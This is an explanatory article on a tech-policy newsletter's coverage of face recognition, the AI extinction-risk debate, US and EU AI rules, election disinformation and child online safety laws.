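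Police have continued to make wrongful arrests involving face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented arrests in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The true number could be higher, because people who never learn that police used face recognition can't report it.

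The ACLU of Massachusetts (2023) told lawmakers that every wrongful arrest from face recognition known at the time had happened where no state law governed police use of the technology. This suggests that rules may prevent such arrests but doesn't prove it, because few states had any rules, so most arrests of any kind would have happened in states without them.

Which rules a state chooses also matters. Detroit tightened its policy in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by a man named Williams. Its police can no longer seek an arrest warrant based on a face recognition result alone, or go straight from a result to asking a witness to identify the suspect. The Massachusetts bill has no equivalent limits. It would control when police may run a face recognition search and what defendants learn afterwards, but an officer with a valid warrant for the search could still trust the match too much.

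## The Technocrat and the debate over AI rules

Ryan-Mosley wrote The Technocrat every week from early 2023 until they left the magazine in January 2024. When the newsletter began, ChatGPT had just come out and governments were starting to write rules for AI. Ryan-Mosley doubted that companies' promises could replace law, and wrote far more about the harm AI was already doing than about the risk of human extinction. They also expected new laws meant to protect children online to cause problems.

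### Launch, format and end

In an entry for the 2023 Online Journalism Awards, MIT Technology Review (2023) described The Technocrat as one of five weekly newsletters it had launched in late 2022. Each had its own reporter and day of the week, and The Technocrat came out on Fridays. Together the newsletters had almost 400,000 subscribers.

The Technocrat probably started a little later than the group. Its earliest known issue is about how the Supreme Court might change Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. MediaWell's *Section 230*, a list of articles on the subject, dates the web version to February 13, 2023. That was a Monday, so subscribers probably got the issue by email the Friday before. The Court did not change Section 230 when it ruled that May. On its website, the magazine introduced The Technocrat as a newsletter "about power,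 politics, and Silicon Valley".

The last known issue of The Technocrat, about technology in the 2024 elections, appears to be Ryan-Mosley's farewell. It is unknown whether another writer took over the newsletter or the magazine closed it.

The July 21, 2023 issue shows the format. It opened with a greeting, followed by the lead essay, on the stalled campaign to restrict face recognition. "What else I'm reading" had three short notes on the week's news and other people's articles. "What I learned this week" was about a colleague's story on a faulty app that migrants were using to book appointments at the US border. Ryan-Mosley wrote in the first person and signed off with their first name.

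Ryan-Mosley used most of the lead essay to summarise their longer story on face recognition, and gave their own view only in the last two paragraphs. The short notes had less reporting and more opinion. In one, Ryan-Mosley wondered whether the Justice Department could "eventually do something to break up Big Tech", which sounds like a hope. Readers could easily tell such remarks from the reporting, but Ryan-Mosley had no room to defend them in a note of two or three sentences.

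### Extinction risk and present harms

In the spring of 2023, several prominent people in AI warned that it could wipe out humanity. They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023), the June 9 issue of The Technocrat, compared these warnings with what Ryan-Mosley had heard while following RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica, online.

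Speakers at the conference were more worried about companies racing for profit. Gideon Lichfield, who had edited MIT Technology Review before moving to Wired, told Google's Kent Walker that everyone was "jumping into the void" because Google and Microsoft were trying to beat each other. Walker replied that AI could bring benefits in areas like drug discovery.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who says Google fired her for raising concerns about the technology, called talk of existential risk a "diversion tactic" by people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. She also mocked Hinton for comparing GPT-4 to a butterfly and then, a few months later, treating AI as a threat to humanity. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked, "Whose extinction?" and found the warnings a bit cynical when AI was already harming marginalised people.

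Ryan-Mosley then listed harms that researchers had already documented. Social media algorithms favoured extreme content whether or not it was true, and chatbots added convincing falsehoods. Some governments had used biased software to score people for the risk of welfare fraud. Companies had trained their models on personal data from the web and had said little about what that data included. Kaltheuner was especially worried about the use of chatbots in mental health therapy. Several families have since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their relatives to kill themselves.

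Gebru's argument about money is weaker than it sounds. Hinton had just left Google and Bengio worked at a university, and a warning can be right even if the person giving it profits from AI. Kaltheuner had a better point, since attention is limited and the people she described needed help immediately, but harm today doesn't make a later catastrophe less likely.

The headline puts Ryan-Mosley on the critics' side. Ryan-Mosley quoted none of the people who had given the warnings, and did not explain why those people thought AI could escape human control. Nor did Ryan-Mosley say how likely they themselves thought extinction was. In January 2024 they briefly returned to the subject and repeated the critics' fear that hype about extinction would distract from problems such as medical AI that misdiagnoses Black and brown patients more often. They described the wider debate as being about "the coming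 robot wars", which suggests they didn't take it very seriously. No article by Ryan-Mosley on loss of control has been found. The dispute is still open in 2026, and Hinton and Bengio have kept up their warnings.

### Promises or binding law

On the morning the July 2023 issue came out, the White House announced that seven AI companies had promised, among other things, to watermark AI-generated content and let outsiders review their systems. In a short note in that issue, Ryan-Mosley wrote that the voluntary commitments were "better than nothing" but seemed "pretty fluffy", and that they left out transparency and data privacy.

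This first reaction was slightly unfair, because the companies had also promised to publish reports on what their systems could and couldn't do, and to study risks to privacy. But they had not promised to disclose their training data, which Ryan-Mosley had complained about in June, and nobody could force them to keep the promises they had made.

Ryan-Mosley's doubts went beyond the commitments. In the January 2024 essay that Government Technology reposted, they wrote that the US had no plans for "putting the screws to Big Tech". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 left each government agency to write its own rules and relied heavily on the companies' cooperation. Congress had held forums to teach lawmakers about AI, but most of the guests came from the industry. Four federal agencies had warned that AI could automate unlawful discrimination, and Ryan-Mosley thought it "far from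 clear" how anyone would monitor or prevent this. (When MIT Technology Review (2024) promoted the essay to readers, it gave Ryan-Mosley's title as senior tech policy reporter, so they had the new job by that January.)

The main argument for a lighter approach is that technology changes faster than lawmakers can write rules, so a detailed law may soon be out of date. Ryan-Mosley accepted that this was a real difficulty, having seen it happen with social media, self-driving cars and blockchain.

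Some promises have since become law, mostly in the states. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules as part of a budget bill. The Senate later removed the moratorium from the bill.

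### The executive order and Europe's AI Act

Ryan-Mosley's first article on the executive order was more favourable. According to MIT Technology Review's summary line, experts saw the order's emphasis on transparency, watermarking and content labels as important progress. Transparency was one of the two things Ryan-Mosley had found missing in July. Ryan-Mosley then wrote an article on watermarking, the technology on which the order had made "a big bet".

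Boston Global Forum's *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024) reposts the sections on the United States and Europe from Ryan-Mosley's outlook for 2024, written with Heikkilä and Yang. Ryan-Mosley probably wrote the section on the United States, since they later quoted a passage from it as their own. Heikkilä may have written most of the section on Europe, since she wrote the magazine's AI newsletter.

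The American section forecast that agencies would carry out many parts of the order in 2024, and that the United States would start grading uses of AI by risk, as Europe was doing. It cited Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which it identified as an industry lobbying group. It also warned that the presidential election would influence the debate. Donald Trump won the election and revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

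Congress did pass a law on one subject Ryan-Mosley had covered, fake sexual images made with AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without consent and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. Ryan-Mosley had written about the high-school case with more than 30 victims, and later about a 15-year-old victim who was lobbying for new laws.

Europe had a much broader law, the EU's AI Act. Most uses of AI need no special treatment under the Act, but those that could seriously affect people's rights, in areas such as education, health care and policing, must meet standards for documentation and training data. The Act bans a few uses, including emotion recognition at work and in schools. Companies with the most powerful models must assess the risks and report serious incidents, although, according to the outlook, they would judge for themselves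 whether their models were powerful enough for these rules to apply.

The outlook described the limit on police too broadly. It said European police would need a court's approval to use "the technology" in public places, for purposes such as fighting terrorism or finding a missing person. That limit applies only to live face recognition and similar ways of identifying people, and police can use other kinds of AI without court approval. It is looser than the Massachusetts bill's ban on live recognition.

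The magazine's timetable for the Act was fairly accurate. The outlook called the end of 2024 the most optimistic date for the bans, and they took effect in February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed that August, a year after the Act entered into force, as the outlook had predicted. But the European Commission dropped a companion law meant to help people win compensation for harm from AI, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026.

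### Disinformation and elections

In October 2023, Ryan-Mosley wrote "How generative AI is boosting the spread of disinformation and propaganda", about a report from Freedom House, an American nonprofit that tracks internet freedom. Freedom House found that people had used generative AI to distort information on political or social issues in at least 16 countries between June 2022 and May 2023. It thought this was probably an undercount, according to Eco-Business' *AI supercharges disinformation and censorship, report warns*.

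The report also found that laws in at least 22 of the 70 countries it covered required or encouraged social media companies to use machine learning to remove speech the authorities disliked. This makes censorship cheaper, because a government no longer needs people to read every post.

Freedom House's count shows how widely the tools had spread, but not whether they fooled anyone. Gizmodo cited two examples from the American presidential campaign. Trump had mocked Ron DeSantis, a Republican rival, with fake audio of George Soros, Adolf Hitler and the Devil, which nobody would have taken for real. DeSantis's side answered with fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the health official many Republicans despised, and these could have deceived people.

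Ryan-Mosley expected worse in 2024. In a December issue of The Technocrat, MIT Technology Review (2023) told readers to prepare for more than 40 national elections while social media companies were going through big changes. A few weeks later, Ryan-Mosley wrote that generative AI would affect the elections "likely in a dramatic and unprecedented way", but that it was hard to predict how. In their last issue, they mentioned realistic AI robocalls as one danger. That month, New Hampshire voters got calls in a fake Biden voice telling them not to vote in the primary.

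But the dramatic effect didn't come. Later in 2024, MIT Technology Review published *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, which took the opposite view. Ryan-Mosley's more modest claim, that AI helps people produce propaganda, has better support. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI. After it adopted AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as the old ones.

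### Child online safety laws

Ryan-Mosley first wrote about child safety laws in April 2023, when dozens of bills were before state legislatures. *Why child safety bills are popping up all over the US*, published in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that the bills had very different effects on privacy. California's law limited the data companies could collect on users under 18 and required websites to estimate users' ages, which many already did for advertising. Utah and Arkansas wanted social media companies to confirm the age of every user, including adults, and to get a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. Utah would also let parents read their children's private messages and require parental consent for children to use social media between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m.

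Supporters of these laws mainly want either to make the internet itself safer for children or to help parents keep their children away from material they consider unsafe, according to ProMarket's *Are We Tumbling Toward an Adults Only Internet* (2024). Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, predicted that people would look back in ten years and conclude, "We destroyed a generation with this stuff." Ryan-Mosley's newsletter provided some evidence for the supporters in June 2023, when it relayed an investigation's finding that large networks of Instagram accounts were posting child sexual abuse material. Ryan-Mosley called it shocking that the company's moderators had missed them.

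On October 2, 2023, Ryan-Mosley presented the other side in MIT Technology Review's *Child online safety laws will actually hurt kids, critics say*, having set out much of the critics' case in April. To check a child's age, a website has to check everyone's, and Ryan-Mosley asked whether people wanted to give Meta their driver's licences. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, warned that if the law was vague, companies afraid of lawsuits would remove too much. One Texas bill was meant to keep minors from information that could lead to eating disorders, but it was unclear what that covered, so a nervous company might also remove advice on recovery.

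These are good arguments against age checks and vague content bans, but much weaker ones against limits on data collection or app design. Ryan-Mosley's reporting on beauty filters had shown why design matters. Public Knowledge's *Congress Is Still Getting Kids' Online Safety Wrong* makes a similar distinction. The group opposes bills that would shut younger children out of social media and wants Congress to focus on platform design.

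As Ryan-Mosley had expected, the state laws ended up in court. Federal judges blocked the Arkansas law in August 2023 and California's the following month. But age checks kept spreading, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. Pratt Institute's *Children's Rights and the Child Proofed Internet* counts 25 states with laws that restrict access by age and 19 online safety bills in Congress. ConsumerAffairs' *Blanket restrictions not the answer to keeping kids safe online, group says* reports that Public Knowledge would accept age checks where the risk justifies them.

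Lawsuits over app design, such as the one Meta and YouTube lost in March 2026, are another way to hold technology companies accountable. QOSHE's *Last Week's Landmark Verdicts Against Big Tech Have a Surprise Ally* (2026) argues that this verdict and another from the same week threaten the legal protection that technology companies have long had in court. Unlike the laws in Utah and Arkansas, these lawsuits don't require every user to prove their age.
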